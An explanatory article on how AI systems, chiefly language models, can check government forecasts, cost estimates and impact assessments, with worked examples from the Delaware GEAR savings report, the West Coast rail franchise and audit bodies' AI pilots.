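# Using AI systems to audit and check government analysis: reliability and oversight

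## What is government analysis, and who checks it now?

Government analysis is the forecasts, impact assessments, cost estimates, evaluations and intelligence judgements that officials produce to inform decisions. Ministers and legislators usually act on it without redoing any of it, and outsiders who might object seldom have the time, data or standing to challenge it. AI systems can now read these documents in full, follow their references, redo their calculations and produce rival forecasts. An AI checker is an AI system that someone uses to test a piece of government analysis. The user may be the department that produced it, an auditor, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper. An AI checker's usefulness depends on what goes wrong in official analysis and how much of that existing checkers already catch.

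Government analysis includes forecasts, cost estimates, impact assessments and intelligence judgements. A forecast projects what will happen, often on stated assumptions. Each winter, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US legislature's budget agency, projects federal deficits and debt over ten years if current law generally stays in place. A cost estimate puts a price on one proposal. For the budget legislation of 2022, CBO estimated the cost of the clean energy grants, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost of the tax credits. An impact assessment sets out the costs, benefits and other effects of a proposed rule or policy. The UK's housing ministry wrote a set of them for the Future Homes and Buildings Standards, which aim to cut the energy use and carbon emissions of new buildings. In an intelligence judgement, analysts draw a conclusion from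 incomplete and often secret evidence. US agencies stated in their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

### The present checkers

In the United States, the main check on regulation is within the executive branch. Successive presidents from 1974 onwards ordered agencies to analyse the expected effects of their proposed rules, and Ronald Reagan centralised the review of those analyses in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office, as *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* recounts. Reagan's order told agencies not to regulate unless total benefits exceeded total costs, while Bill Clinton's required only that benefits justify the costs. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) describes the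 budget office reading every draft and final analysis and returning inadequate ones for redrafting. But the reviewers answer to the same president as most of the agencies they review, and bills in Congress get no equivalent treatment. Some statutes also limit how analysis can be used. The Clean Air Act forbids the government to consider costs when it sets standards for outdoor air, so a cost-benefit analysis cannot lawfully decide those standards, however good it is.

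In the UK, an outside panel called the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks government assessments. It began in 2009 as an ad hoc adviser commenting on assessments that were already public, according to its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024). Its members are economists and generalists from business and universities, chosen through open competition, though its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025* names the Department for Business and Trade as its sponsor. According to *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025), the committee gives an assessment a red rating, "not fit for purpose", if the rationale for intervening, the choice of options or the case for the preferred option falls short. It also grades other parts, such as the plan for monitoring results, from good to very weak, but these grades cannot turn a rating red. It does not comment on the merits of the policy.

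A red rating does not stop a rule either. The Regulatory Policy Committee gave one to the Future Homes and Buildings Standards assessments on 16 February 2026, but its March notice still named the regulations that would bring the standards into force (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). Sometimes legislation reaches Parliament without a committee opinion that should have been available. The committee has issued a public statement whenever this happens since 2023, and in February 2025 it reported that the problem was continuing (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025). Early in his tenure, its chair, Stephen Gibson, conceded in The House's *Reforming the Better Regulation Framework is an opportunity to work more closely* that relatively few MPs and peers knew the committee existed. He suggested that a department wanting to proceed despite a red rating should have to explain itself to a select committee.

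Congress went further in 1974, when it set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to supply budget figures independent of the president's budget office. The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the agency publishes about a thousand estimates a year (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). It also re-estimates the president's budget each year using its own economic forecast and methods, so that Congress can compare the two sets of numbers. This is a stronger check than a rating, which only grades the original analysis. The estimates are advisory, though, and CBO makes no policy recommendations. It also produces official forecasts of its own and reports on how accurate its past projections were.

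Audit institutions are public bodies, independent of the executive, that examine how government spends money and performs, usually after the fact. The US Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and the National Audit Office reports to the UK Parliament. Both have rights of access to departments' records, and both can recommend changes but not order them. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the British auditors examine whether a department used its money economically, efficiently and effectively, but bars them from questioning the merits of the policy objective. These bodies mostly do not check intelligence judgements, which the intelligence agencies hold to their own written analytic standards.

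### How good the analysis is

The fullest American exercise in scoring government analysis is now old, but its results suggest that the standard was not high. A nine-member team at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the analysis supporting every economically significant rule that agencies proposed in 2008. The team used twelve criteria, each scored from 0 (no useful content) to 5 (comprehensive, with potential best practices), for a maximum of 60 points. Some criteria concerned openness, meaning whether an interested citizen could find the analysis, follow it and check its data. Others concerned the substance: the outcomes sought, the underlying problem, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits. The rest concerned whether the agency had used the analysis and had made plans to track the results.

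The average score was 27 points, or 45%. A Department of Transportation fuel economy rule scored highest, with 43, and a Social Security Administration rule scored lowest, with 7. Rules that mainly decide how the government spends money averaged 17, compared with 32 for the others. More than 40% of the proposals contained no evidence that the agency had used the analysis. A follow-up, *Assessing the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, added the 2009 rules and found that quality had changed little between the Bush and Obama administrations.

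Harrington and Morgenstern list the Mercatus Center among research organisations known for a point of view on regulation, so some suspicion is fair. The method addresses much of this concern because two people scored each analysis and discussed significant differences, and the team published notes justifying every score. The more important limit is that the scorers, who were trained and read everything, did not rerun any models or verify the underlying data.

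British figures are more recent. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) covers 174 impact assessments since 2020 and shows a decline in three of four areas.

| Share of assessments rated good or satisfactory | Before April 2022 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and options | 84% | 71% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 90% | 76% |
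| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Monitoring and evaluation plans | 63% | 71% |

The share of impact assessments that the Regulatory Policy Committee rejected on first submission rose from 18% to 40% in the first two years of the data, then fell to 29%. Results varied widely between departments. In the committee's *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025), 79% of ratings were good or satisfactory for each of the business and culture departments, compared with 50% for education and 48% for housing. The committee rejected 60% of the Treasury's assessments on first submission and none of the Foreign Office's.

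These are the committee's own marks, so stricter marking would look the same as weaker assessments. A single department's score can also rest on very few assessments. *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026) ranks any department with at least five submissions, and with five, one bad assessment moves the score by twenty points. It covers 122 assessments under the 2023 rules, including early-stage ones, and its figures are not comparable with those from 2025. Scrutiny did raise the ratings, from 70% green at first submission to 95% by the end. Some of that gain must come from departments learning to satisfy the marker, but they revised the assessments before the final rating, when changes could still matter.

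Governments check far less often whether the predictions came true. The Mercatus scorers found that the weakest part of the American analyses was their plans for checking a rule's actual effects. In the UK, the law requires departments to review many rules after they take effect. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May.

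### Five kinds of error

A minister can learn from a grade that an analysis is weak, but the grade doesn't show where to look for the errors. Sorting errors by what it takes to find them helps a checker do that.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to find, because anyone with the figures can redo the calculations. They include wrong sums, units or formulas, benefits counted twice, and future costs discounted incorrectly. Sourcing errors, where a claim has no source or has one that does not support it, take more reading to find. The Mercatus team found a clear example in a proposed rule on crane safety at construction sites. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, named the accidents it hoped to prevent, but offered little more than a statement that "OSHA analysis" showed the rule would prevent them.

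A hidden assumption is a premise that drives the result but is unstated or undefended in the document. The checker usually needs the model itself to find it. An omitted alternative is even harder to find, because nothing on the page is wrong and the checker has to know what else the department could have done. Such omissions are common. Harrington and Morgenstern report a survey by Robert Hahn and colleagues of 48 US analyses from 1996 to 1999. A third of the analyses discussed no alternative to the regulation, and only a quarter worked out the costs and benefits of one.

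Overconfidence means stating a conclusion with more certainty than the evidence allows, for example by giving a single figure when the evidence supports only a wide range. The Iraq estimate is the notorious example. One wrong judgement rarely proves overconfidence, because an event that analysts call 80% likely should still fail to happen one time in five. Proving it takes a long run of judgements with known outcomes.

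### The West Coast franchise and the Aqua Book

Several of these errors occurred in one British procurement. In 2012 the Department for Transport was choosing a company to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than thirteen years. Such operators have little capital, and if one goes bust, the department has to take the railway back early. It therefore reserved the right to require a loan from a bidder's parent group to support the bid, and a bidder that could not secure the loan would be excluded. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), written by a non-executive member of its board, describes what happened next.

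Officials told bidders that they would run each bid through a model with 500 economic scenarios, see how often the operator defaulted, and raise the loan until defaults fell to an acceptable level. An internal paper set that level at 4.4%, or 22 scenarios in 500. But the model's outputs were in real terms, which leave out future inflation, and officials read them as cash amounts. This error alone understated the loans by nearly 50%. The model also used an elasticity of 1.4, meaning that revenue grows by 1.4% when the economy grows by 1%, while the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8 to adjust their revenue forecasts. Using 1.8 would have made the loans significantly higher. The department therefore accepted a much higher risk of default than its target.

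The project team had known from early on that the model was designed for a different job, calibrating a scheme to share revenue risk. The team also feared a legal challenge if bidders saw the model, so it gave them a one-page table of illustrative figures instead, and no bidder could redo the calculation. The committee of senior officials that set the loans then departed from the published method, chose amounts it thought appropriate, and treated the bidders inconsistently. The minister was given inaccurate accounts of how the committee had reached those amounts. The department announced on 15 August that it meant to award the franchise to First, and the government cancelled the competition on 3 October. Out-Law News put the estimated cost of refunding the four bidders at £40 million.

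A checker who compared the model with the bidders' guidance could have caught both the inflation slip and the clash between 1.4 and 1.8. Recalculation would not have caught the committee's change of method, which happened in a meeting. Quality reviews inside and outside the department had identified significant risks, but the department, under pressure, put finishing on time first. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) likewise blamed unclear roles and inadequate quality assurance. It did not comment on how large the loans should have been.

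The affair led to a review of government models by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's senior official, and to a manual known as the Aqua Book. The latest edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), replaces one from 2015. It requires someone independent of the analyst to check every analysis, with effort in proportion to the risk. It separates verification (whether the analysis meets its specification without errors) from validation (whether it is fit for how people will use it). The inflation slip was a failure of verification, and borrowing a risk-sharing model to size loans was a failure of validation. Analysts should also keep an assumptions log, which would be about the most useful document for an outside checker. It lists each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it, and who signed it off.

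### What a language model is

The 2025 edition also adds guidance on assuring AI, which it usually classes as a "black box", meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not readily how one leads to the other. The AI systems that matter most for checking documents are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and analyse text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next, adds one, and repeats. It stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, not as documents it can look up, so somebody has to include the text of a particular impact assessment in its input. Retrieval software does this by splitting a collection into passages, ranking them by how closely their wording or meaning matches the question, and passing the best matches to the model. Many systems also let the model run further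 searches, or run program code to do sums. Models produce invented facts by the same process as true ones, because a made-up table number can be as probable a continuation as the real one and no step in the basic procedure checks whether the output is true. Retrieval makes invention less likely, but an AI checker can still make the sourcing errors it is meant to find, because the search can miss the right passage and the model can misread a passage or fill a gap with something plausible.

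## How can an AI system check an official document?

The quickest method is to give a language model the document and its source material and ask whether the two agree. Delaware LIVE, a local news outlet, did this in November 2026, just after Governor Matt Meyer announced the annual report of the Government Efficiency and Accountability Review (GEAR), a state programme that tracks agencies' money-saving projects. His press release, *Governor Meyer Releases 2026 Gear Annual Report* (State of Delaware News, 2026), put the savings from 164 projects at about $117 million. For *AI gives citizens a new way to check what government tells them*, the outlet used AI to check whether the two-page release accurately represented the 79-page report. The comparison showed that the report treats the $117 million as planning estimates, not as savings recorded in state budgets, and that the release had left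 out several large costs.

A user who asks the model a single broad question can't tell which sentences it checked, or how. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), by Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University, advises policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. This advice is much easier to follow if the model shows its work in stages. A careful check has seven stages.

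| Step | What the checker needs | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Split the document into claims | The full text, with tables, notes and annexes | None directly |
| Find the source of each claim | The cited works, or a way to search for them | Sourcing errors |
| Judge whether the source supports the claim | The relevant passage and the text around it | Sourcing errors, some overconfidence |
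| Rerun the calculations in code | Input figures and formulas, ideally the spreadsheet | Arithmetic errors, some hidden assumptions |
| Vary the main assumptions | A working model and a defensible range for each assumption | Hidden assumptions, overconfidence |
| Compare the document with a written standard | The standard, turned into specific questions | Omitted alternatives, undefended assumptions |
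| List missing alternatives and contrary evidence | Material from outside the document | Omitted alternatives, overconfidence |

At every step, a useful finding includes the passage in question, the relevant evidence, why that evidence matters, and how confident the checker is. Without the passage and the evidence, a reader has to repeat the search to find out whether the objection is sound.

### Claims and their sources

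Official prose often packs several claims into one sentence. The lead sentence about the Delaware savings contains at least four: GEAR was tracking 164 projects, the count dates from July 2026, the savings come to about $117 million, and that sum is an estimate covering the projects' whole lives. When a model splits the sentence, it has to keep "estimated" and "lifetime" attached to the number. If it drops them, the later steps will test a claim the governor never made, and the checker will raise a false alarm, flagging a correct passage as wrong.

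Splitting the document into separate claims also lets the checker sort them by whether and how they can be verified. The number of projects can be checked against records. A six-month target for certain permits is a statement about the future. The governor's remark that Delawareans deserve an efficient government is a value judgement, which the checker should not assess.

Next, the system looks for the source of each factual claim. If the claim has a footnote, the system fetches the cited work and searches it for the relevant passage. If there is no footnote, it can search the annexes or the web, but it should label anything it finds there as its own discovery, because such a source may show that the claim is true without showing that the department had any basis for making it. If it finds no source, it can report a short finding, such as "This paragraph gives a predicted number of prevented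 accidents without a citation, and nothing in the annexes supports it." It should report this with moderate confidence, because the search may have missed the right page.

The model then compares the claim with the passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Without the third label, the model would have to label irrelevant passages as supporting or contradicting the claim. GEAR's (2026) slides for its July board meeting illustrate all three verdicts. They list projects by department, and the column adds up to 164, so they support the release's count. They would contradict a claim that the state saved $117 million this year, because they describe cumulative totals that include 50 archived projects. They do not address whether total state spending has fallen.

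This comparison can also expose overconfidence, such as when the document changes a source's "may" to "will". But a claim supported by its source can still be false. The release and the slides both rely on figures that the agencies reported themselves, so their agreement shows only that the governor's office copied the state's number correctly.

### Redoing the sums

A language model can produce a plausible but wrong sum, just as it can invent a plausible fact, so it should check the arithmetic by writing and running a short program. The program calculates exactly, and anyone can inspect the code. The best input is the department's own spreadsheet. If the department has published only a PDF, the model has to work out the formulas from the prose, and a mismatch with the published figures may mean that the model inferred the wrong method.

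GEAR's slides contain enough information to recalculate the $117 million figure. GEAR assigns most projects to bands and counts a fixed amount for each project in a band, rather than adding up individually calculated savings.

| Category | Projects | Amount counted for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over $1 million) | 23 | $1 million | $23.0 million |
| Medium ($250,000 to $1 million) | 41 | $625,000 | $25.6 million |
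| Low (up to $250,000) | 76 | $125,000 | $9.5 million |
| Negative (costs exceed savings) | 5 | −$125,000 | −$0.6 million |
| Actual | 8 | Project leads' own figures | $59.0 million |
| Unreported | 11 | Nothing yet | – |
| **All projects** | **164** | | **$116.5 million** |

The state's sum is correct, apart from rounding. Rebuilding it also shows that eight projects supply half the total. GEAR labels these eight "actual", which it defines as savings that the project leads have calculated, although the word suggests money already saved.

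According to CoastTV's *Delaware GEAR report identifies $117 million in estimated government savings*, the report credits the state's budget office with more than $76 million in savings on property. Yet all eight "actual" projects total only $59 million, and no other project counts for more than $1 million. Some of the property savings must therefore be outside the $117 million, counted at less than their full value, or spread over many other projects. The slides don't show which. Nothing here shows that either figure is wrong, so a checker should ask the state to explain the difference.

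Recalculation also catches small errors. One slide describes cutting the turnaround for underwater-work permits from two years to six months as a 70% "increase", when it is a 75% reduction. Another gives the share of projects reporting a figure as about 94%, though 153 out of 164 is 93%. The permit figure is worth correcting, but the other error is too small to report, and readers will soon stop paying attention to a checker that gives both the same prominence.

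All this depends on having the numbers, which the bidders for the West Coast franchise did not.

### Changing the assumptions

A correct calculation can still depend on an assumption that the document barely mentions. To find such assumptions, the checker changes one at a time, within a defensible range, and records whether the conclusion still holds.

A check can start with GEAR's band values. GEAR counts Medium and Low projects at the midpoint of their bands. If all of them came in at the bottom of their bands, the total would fall to about $92 million, and if all came in at the top, it would rise to about $141 million. High projects, which GEAR counts at the minimum for their band, could push it higher still. So "roughly a hundred million dollars" is fairly well supported, but "$117 million" is more precise than the method allows. A year earlier, the programme's then director, Charles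 Clark, called the previous total a "rough order of magnitude" figure in Delaware Public Media's *First GEAR report under Gov. Matt Meyer released* (2025). The eight "actual" projects affect the total more than any of the bands. Without them it drops to $57.5 million, so their calculations are the ones to ask for.

A less visible assumption concerns what counts as a saving. The slides give draft results for a permitting exercise in Kent County, which convert 1,600 staff hours a year into $120,000, or $75 an hour. The office will still spend that $120,000 unless it employs fewer people or pays less overtime. As Delaware LIVE points out, making an employee more productive does not automatically make government cheaper. Adjusting the band values would not reveal this problem, so the checker has to examine what the figure measures.

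The discount rate deserves particular attention in a full cost-benefit analysis. It is the annual percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with money today. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* now. For example, a hypothetical flood barrier costs $100 million today and prevents $50 million of damage in each of years 5, 10 and 15. The figures below are in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest million.

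| When | Cost or benefit | Value today at 3% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Year 5 | +50 | +43 | +36 |
| Year 10 | +50 | +37 | +25 |
| Year 15 | +50 | +32 | +18 |
| **Net benefit** | **+50** | **+12** | **−21** |

At 7%, for example, the benefit in year 5 is worth 50 ÷ 1.07^5, or about 36. The barrier has a net benefit of $12 million at 3% and a net loss of $21 million at 7%, although its cost and the damage it prevents are the same in both columns. The net benefit becomes negative when the rate exceeds about 4.3%.

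If a department used a 3% discount rate and published only that column, its arithmetic would be correct. The checker would report that the claim of a net benefit holds only for discount rates below about 4.3%, and that the document tests only 3%. It can be highly confident in that finding, but it has no grounds for confidence about which rate is right.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of combinations. If the rate rises from 3% to 4%, or if it stays at 3% and the benefits turn out 8% smaller, the barrier's benefits still exceed its costs by about $3 million. If both happen, its costs exceed its benefits by about $6 million. A program can easily run thousands of such combinations, but somebody has to choose the ranges, and a person who wants the conclusion to fail can usually find a range that makes it fail. The checker should publish its ranges and the reason for each.

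### Standards and omissions

Many governments have written standards for what good analysis should contain. An AI system can turn a standard into questions and answer each one by quoting a passage from the document that meets the requirement or stating that none does. The Regulatory Policy Committee's tests and the Aqua Book would both work for this. GEAR has a simpler standard. Every entry in the annual report must describe the problem, the proposed solution, the actual solution if it was different, and the results, with numbers.

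A presentation at the July board meeting shows how the comparison works. Delaware's Department of Justice reported that it had published 5 of 11 planned public data dashboards, which would satisfy the rule about numbers. Its list of benefits would not satisfy the rule, because it includes faster responses to requests and a "significant reduction in manual reporting" without a figure for either. The department broke no rule, since this was a talk and not an entry in the report, but the missing figures are clear enough to act on.

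In this step, the model may check only that a section exists, without checking that it contains any real analysis. A section headed "Alternatives", for example, can dismiss each alternative in a sentence. Reviewers should ask the model whether the analysis works out the costs and benefits of at least one alternative, and where in the document it does so.

Searching for what a document leaves out is harder, because there is no passage to test. Delaware LIVE had an advantage here, since the full report served as a list of things the press release could have mentioned. The comparison produced four:

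- Delaware has appropriated $130.5 million to replace its ageing finance, payroll, pension and personnel systems, and the total cost may exceed $150 million.
- Gross spending on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, part of the cost of state employees' health benefits, should rise from $84.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $127.5 million in fiscal 2027.
- A law requiring permits to buy handguns would need 29 more civilian employees and 10 more sworn officers.
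- GEAR proposes moving towards a service-improvement office, with decisions on permanent staff and funding possibly coming in fiscal 2028.

These omissions are not equally relevant. The computer systems most deserve mention in the release, because GEAR follows that project and its cost exceeds the estimated savings from all 164 projects combined. That cost does not cancel the savings, however, since the state would probably have had to replace old systems anyway. Spending on weight-loss drugs and staffing for handgun permits have little to do with whether the 164 projects save money. A model asked to find omissions will list some whether or not they matter, so a person has to decide which of them would have changed a reader's mind.

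Most documents do not come with a fuller version to compare against, so the checker has to search earlier drafts, consultation responses, other governments' assessments and the research literature. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes research tools that break a complex question into smaller ones, answer them in sequence and assemble a report on the evidence. It also finds that governments still make limited use of AI in policy evaluation.

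Such tools favour options that people have already written about. Fourie and colleagues warn that a model's output largely omits whatever is missing from its training data. A web search only partly helps, because it won't find options that nobody has published on. To be useful, a finding about a missing alternative should name it, cite a place that tried it or a study that estimated its cost, and explain why this department could have used it. Saying only that the department could have considered more options is not useful, because that is true of any document.

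In the same way, contrary evidence can show that a conclusion is too confident. If the conclusion is a forecast, an outsider can also make a competing forecast and wait to see which is more accurate, though this takes more than reading.

### What the Delaware comparison found

Written out in full, the main finding about the press release would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Passage | "approximately $117 million in estimated lifetime savings" |
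| Evidence | The full report treats the total as planning estimates. In the July slides, 145 of the 153 projects with a figure carry a fixed band value. |
| Reason | A reader could take the total for money already saved, or for one year's savings. |
| Confidence | High that the total is an estimate; low on how far state spending will fall |

The governor's statement is not false, but it lacks a qualification. He correctly called the savings "estimated" and "lifetime", but did not explain how rough the estimates were or that most of the total was not new. According to GEAR, the equivalent figures were $101 million in 2024 and $110 million in 2025, so the total grew by about $7 million in the past year. Some of the savings also depend on unfinished work. In July, 45 of the 164 projects were still in their initiating or planning phases or were on hold.

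A checker that could only answer "true" or "false" would have failed here, because "true" would have hidden the qualification and "false" would have accused the governor of something he had not done. Delaware LIVE avoided both mistakes. The article says outright that the claim was not false and that the omissions do not establish any intent to mislead. Its evidence is weaker, because it lists its findings without page numbers, even though it advises voters to ask an AI system for the page or passage behind each answer.

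Readers can also find this qualification without AI. CoastTV told its audience in a short news story that the total covers projected savings and avoided costs, "not money necessarily already saved". The AI tool offers the same check to readers whose local station has not done it.

### What no reading of the document can reveal

Departments never publish some of the data behind official figures. GEAR's slides give one total for the eight "actual" projects and none of the calculations, so a checker cannot tell from the slides whether those calculations are sound. An auditor with a right of access can demand the files, but a newspaper can only ask for them. Until the files are available, the checker should report that it cannot verify the figure, not that the figure has no basis. Decisions made in conversation, like those of the West Coast franchise committee, are even harder to check.

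Access to government records doesn't help an AI system check a claim if nobody collected the evidence. Eleven GEAR projects have no savings figure. Delaware's planning office has shortened its preliminary land-use review by five business days, but confirming that requires a record of how long the old process took. Showing that the new procedure caused the improvement would require more evidence, such as a comparison with a similar office that kept the old one. If the state never measured these things, a language model could still produce a fluent estimate of the missing measurements, but the estimate would be another unsourced claim.

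A checker also can't settle value judgements, and more evidence would not help. GEAR keeps five projects that it expects to cost more than they bring in, because it values their other results. The state's health department abolished fees for certain drink-driving screenings, and CoastTV reports that this will save participants an estimated $347,250. Unless the service has also become cheaper to run, someone else now pays that money, so whether it belongs in a list of savings depends on whose money the list covers. Choosing a discount rate for the flood barrier is also a value judgement, because a lower rate gives more weight to the people whose homes would flood in fifteen years relative to the taxpayers who would pay for the barrier now. A checker can report that the project passes at 3% and fails at 7%, but if it reports only one of those results, it makes a political choice for the reader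 without disclosing it.

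## What have audit and scrutiny bodies done with AI so far?

Auditors and scrutiny panels can often see documents that a newspaper cannot, so they have more to gain from these methods than Delaware LIVE did. Most of them use AI on payments, accounts or other auditors' reports, and hardly any use it on the reasoning in an impact assessment or a cost estimate. The main exception is the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee.

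### The Regulatory Policy Committee's experiments

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) tried AI tools for several months and described the experience on its blog in December. The tools did well at clerical work. They transcribed meetings accurately enough that the minutes needed only light editing. They searched hundreds of past opinions for what the committee had said on similar issues, faster and more thoroughly than staff could by hand, and they wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents.

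Judging an impact assessment went less well. The committee wrote a "master prompt", a standing set of instructions that makes a language model draft an opinion in the committee's style, but struggled to set how severe the model should be. A harsh setting produced unhelpful objections to everything, and a lenient one missed real gaps in the analysis. The usable range was narrow, and the right setting depended on how good the assessment was, so somebody has to know roughly how good an assessment is before the tool can help to judge it.

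The committee found that AI could check whether an assessment had followed the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, but not whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit analysis were defensible in the circumstances. It also concluded that AI cannot identify the critical weaknesses in an assessment. That is a little hard to reconcile with its remark that a lenient setting misses real gaps, which suggests that a harsher one catches some of them. Perhaps the harsh drafts included the important objections but made them hard to find among trivial ones. Such drafts would still be poor opinions, though an experienced reviewer might find them useful as lists of possible objections.

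The committee's staff judge assessments professionally, so their impressions deserve some weight. But the committee published no figures on how many assessments it had tried, how many faults the drafts caught or missed, or how often a draft agreed with the final opinion. It also did not name the model. It concluded that the work still needs human judgement, "at least for now", a sensible qualification because a newer model might do better on the same documents.

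The committee's next idea was to train the tool on its archive of past opinions, so that the tool might learn the standards the committee applies in practice as well as those in the written guidance. The committee said this might improve the analysis or might only teach the tool to imitate the committee's house style. It could test this by keeping some old cases out of the training data, giving the tool the assessments as departments first submitted them, and counting how many of the committee's objections the tool also raised. The first submissions matter because departments fix most red-rated assessments before the final rating, so a model trained only on final versions would seldom see a bad one.

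The archive may also be too small. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 77 submissions for the year. Of these, 43 were impact assessments under the old rules and only 27 fell under the new ones, which moved the committee's scrutiny to an earlier stage of policymaking. Much of the archive therefore reflects standards the committee has since changed.

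A more ambitious idea was to let analysts across government submit a draft assessment to an AI tool and get comments before they sent it to the committee. Basic errors are easier to fix at that stage. The committee raised three doubts about its own proposal:

- Departments might not use the tool, or might treat it as one more box to tick.
- Analysts might learn to satisfy the tool without improving the analysis.
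- Early comments might create expectations about what the committee would eventually decide, and so weaken the formal review.

Departments can already learn to please a human marker, but a private tool would give them unlimited attempts. How much this matters depends on the type of error. An analyst can only pass a check that recalculates a total by correcting the total, which does no harm. But if a model checks for a discussion of alternatives, the analyst can add paragraphs about options the department never considered. A tool that checked only sums and sources before submission would therefore avoid most of the gaming, and departments would learn less from it about what the committee might decide.

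The committee does not seem to have reported the results of any of this. In June 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Artificial intelligence* page, which collects its blog posts on the subject, still had only the December post. In March ministers were "considering the role" of the committee amid reports that they might abolish it, according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*, and eight business groups wrote to the business secretary in its defence. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) wrote to the prime minister in April, and the first of the committee's functions it praised included spotting significant errors in calculations, which is the part of the job that software can most easily help with. The committee was still working in late November, when Gibson published his count of overdue reviews.

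### Payments, accounts and records

Audit institutions have done much more with AI, mostly on financial data and other records. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, draws on consultations with 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. It identifies four main uses: spotting unusual transactions, processing documents, managing the institution's own knowledge, and predicting where the risks lie so that auditors know where to look.

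Adoption was still at an early stage, and few pilots had become tools that auditors use routinely at scale. Heyaca and Pallotta attribute this to fragmented data systems, a shortage of in-house technical skill and governance rules that are still changing. The problem of fragmented data is easy to underestimate because a pilot can run on one clean set of records, while a working tool has to handle whatever format each department uses.

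Audit bodies' enthusiasm for AI is well ahead of their use of it. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports a survey by Egypt's audit institution of more than 60 of its counterparts, in which 92% believed AI could improve audit results and 90% were planning to bring it into their work. These figures measure hopes and intentions, not how well the tools perform.

Du's examples from the same international congress are more informative. The UK's National Audit Office uses machine learning to analyse fraud risk, commercial software to automate routine tests, and generative AI to help review board minutes. Its head reported time savings but, in Du's account, gave no figures. India's auditors used satellite images to estimate the height and density of trees on plantations they could not reach. They also looked for signs of collusion in procurement, such as rival bidders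 who shared an internet address.

Kenya's audit office gave the most specific number. Its pilot reviews financial statements from over 9,000 public entities, and tasks that used to take from half an hour to several days now take three to five seconds. Du gives no figure for accuracy, and the time saved is of little use if the tool misses misstatements. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who studies government and the internet, told the same congress that governments cannot release machine-learning systems that are "85% correct".

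Norway's auditors came closer to testing an official claim. According to the OECD's *Policy evaluation*, they used machine learning and text mining to classify more than 300,000 police cases, then used the results to evaluate the national effort against cybercrime. The software gave the auditors their own evidence, so they did not have to rely entirely on the police's labels, but it did not examine anyone's argument. The OECD says it made classification more reliable, but again gives no figure.

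India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has since gone further with language models. In November 2026 it was about to introduce one that the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had built for it. Kumar (2026), in *CAG to launch in-house LLM for auditors, boost efficiency in audits*, reports that the developers trained the model on about 65,000 internal inspection reports, along with the auditor's standards and guidelines. The Regulatory Policy Committee's plan for its archive is similar, but the committee has hundreds of documents rather than tens of thousands.

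Krishnan Sangaran Subramanian, the deputy auditor general, said that his staff would load two years of financial statements into the model, which would do all the calculations and show the patterns. Individual auditors will be able to query the model but not upload their own material. This protects confidential data, but it also prevents auditors from using the model to look for problems in a new document. Subramanian said the model would assist with preliminary work, but that "we still have not reached a stage in which it will do an audit".

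The strongest claims India's auditors have made so far are about data analysis in general. According to the Hindustan Times' *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch*, K. Sanjay Murthy, who heads the institution, said that digital access lets audit teams examine full sets of transactions, and that analysing the data before fieldwork has shortened the audit cycle. He did not say by how much. He described the AI projects as ready for a national rollout, so they have probably not produced results yet.

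### Other auditors' reports

In the United States, some of the most active work concerns the single audit, a yearly audit that states, local governments, universities and charities must undergo if they spend at least $1 million of federal money. These audits produce a huge number of reports, and federal officials do not read them all closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a tool that searches and sorts the findings. The tool is first in GAO's March 2026 list of its ten uses of AI.

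| GAO's tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Audit Clearinghouse tool | Searches single audits, picks out persistent problems and predicts risk areas | Operational |
| Topic modelling | Groups large volumes of text by theme, such as public comments on proposed rules | Operational |
| Computer-readable formatting | Extracts information from PDFs and similar files into tables | Operational |
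| Legislative mandates | Finds legislation that orders GAO to carry out a review | Operational |
| Employee survey | Summarises written answers from GAO's staff | Operational |
| Generative AI tool for staff | Gives auditors a general assistant and one point of access to key data sources | Late-stage prototype |
| Congressional outreach | Matches GAO's products to the interests of members of Congress | Early-stage prototype |
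| Performance monitoring | Traces the benefits of GAO's recommendations, including unclaimed ones | Early-stage prototype |
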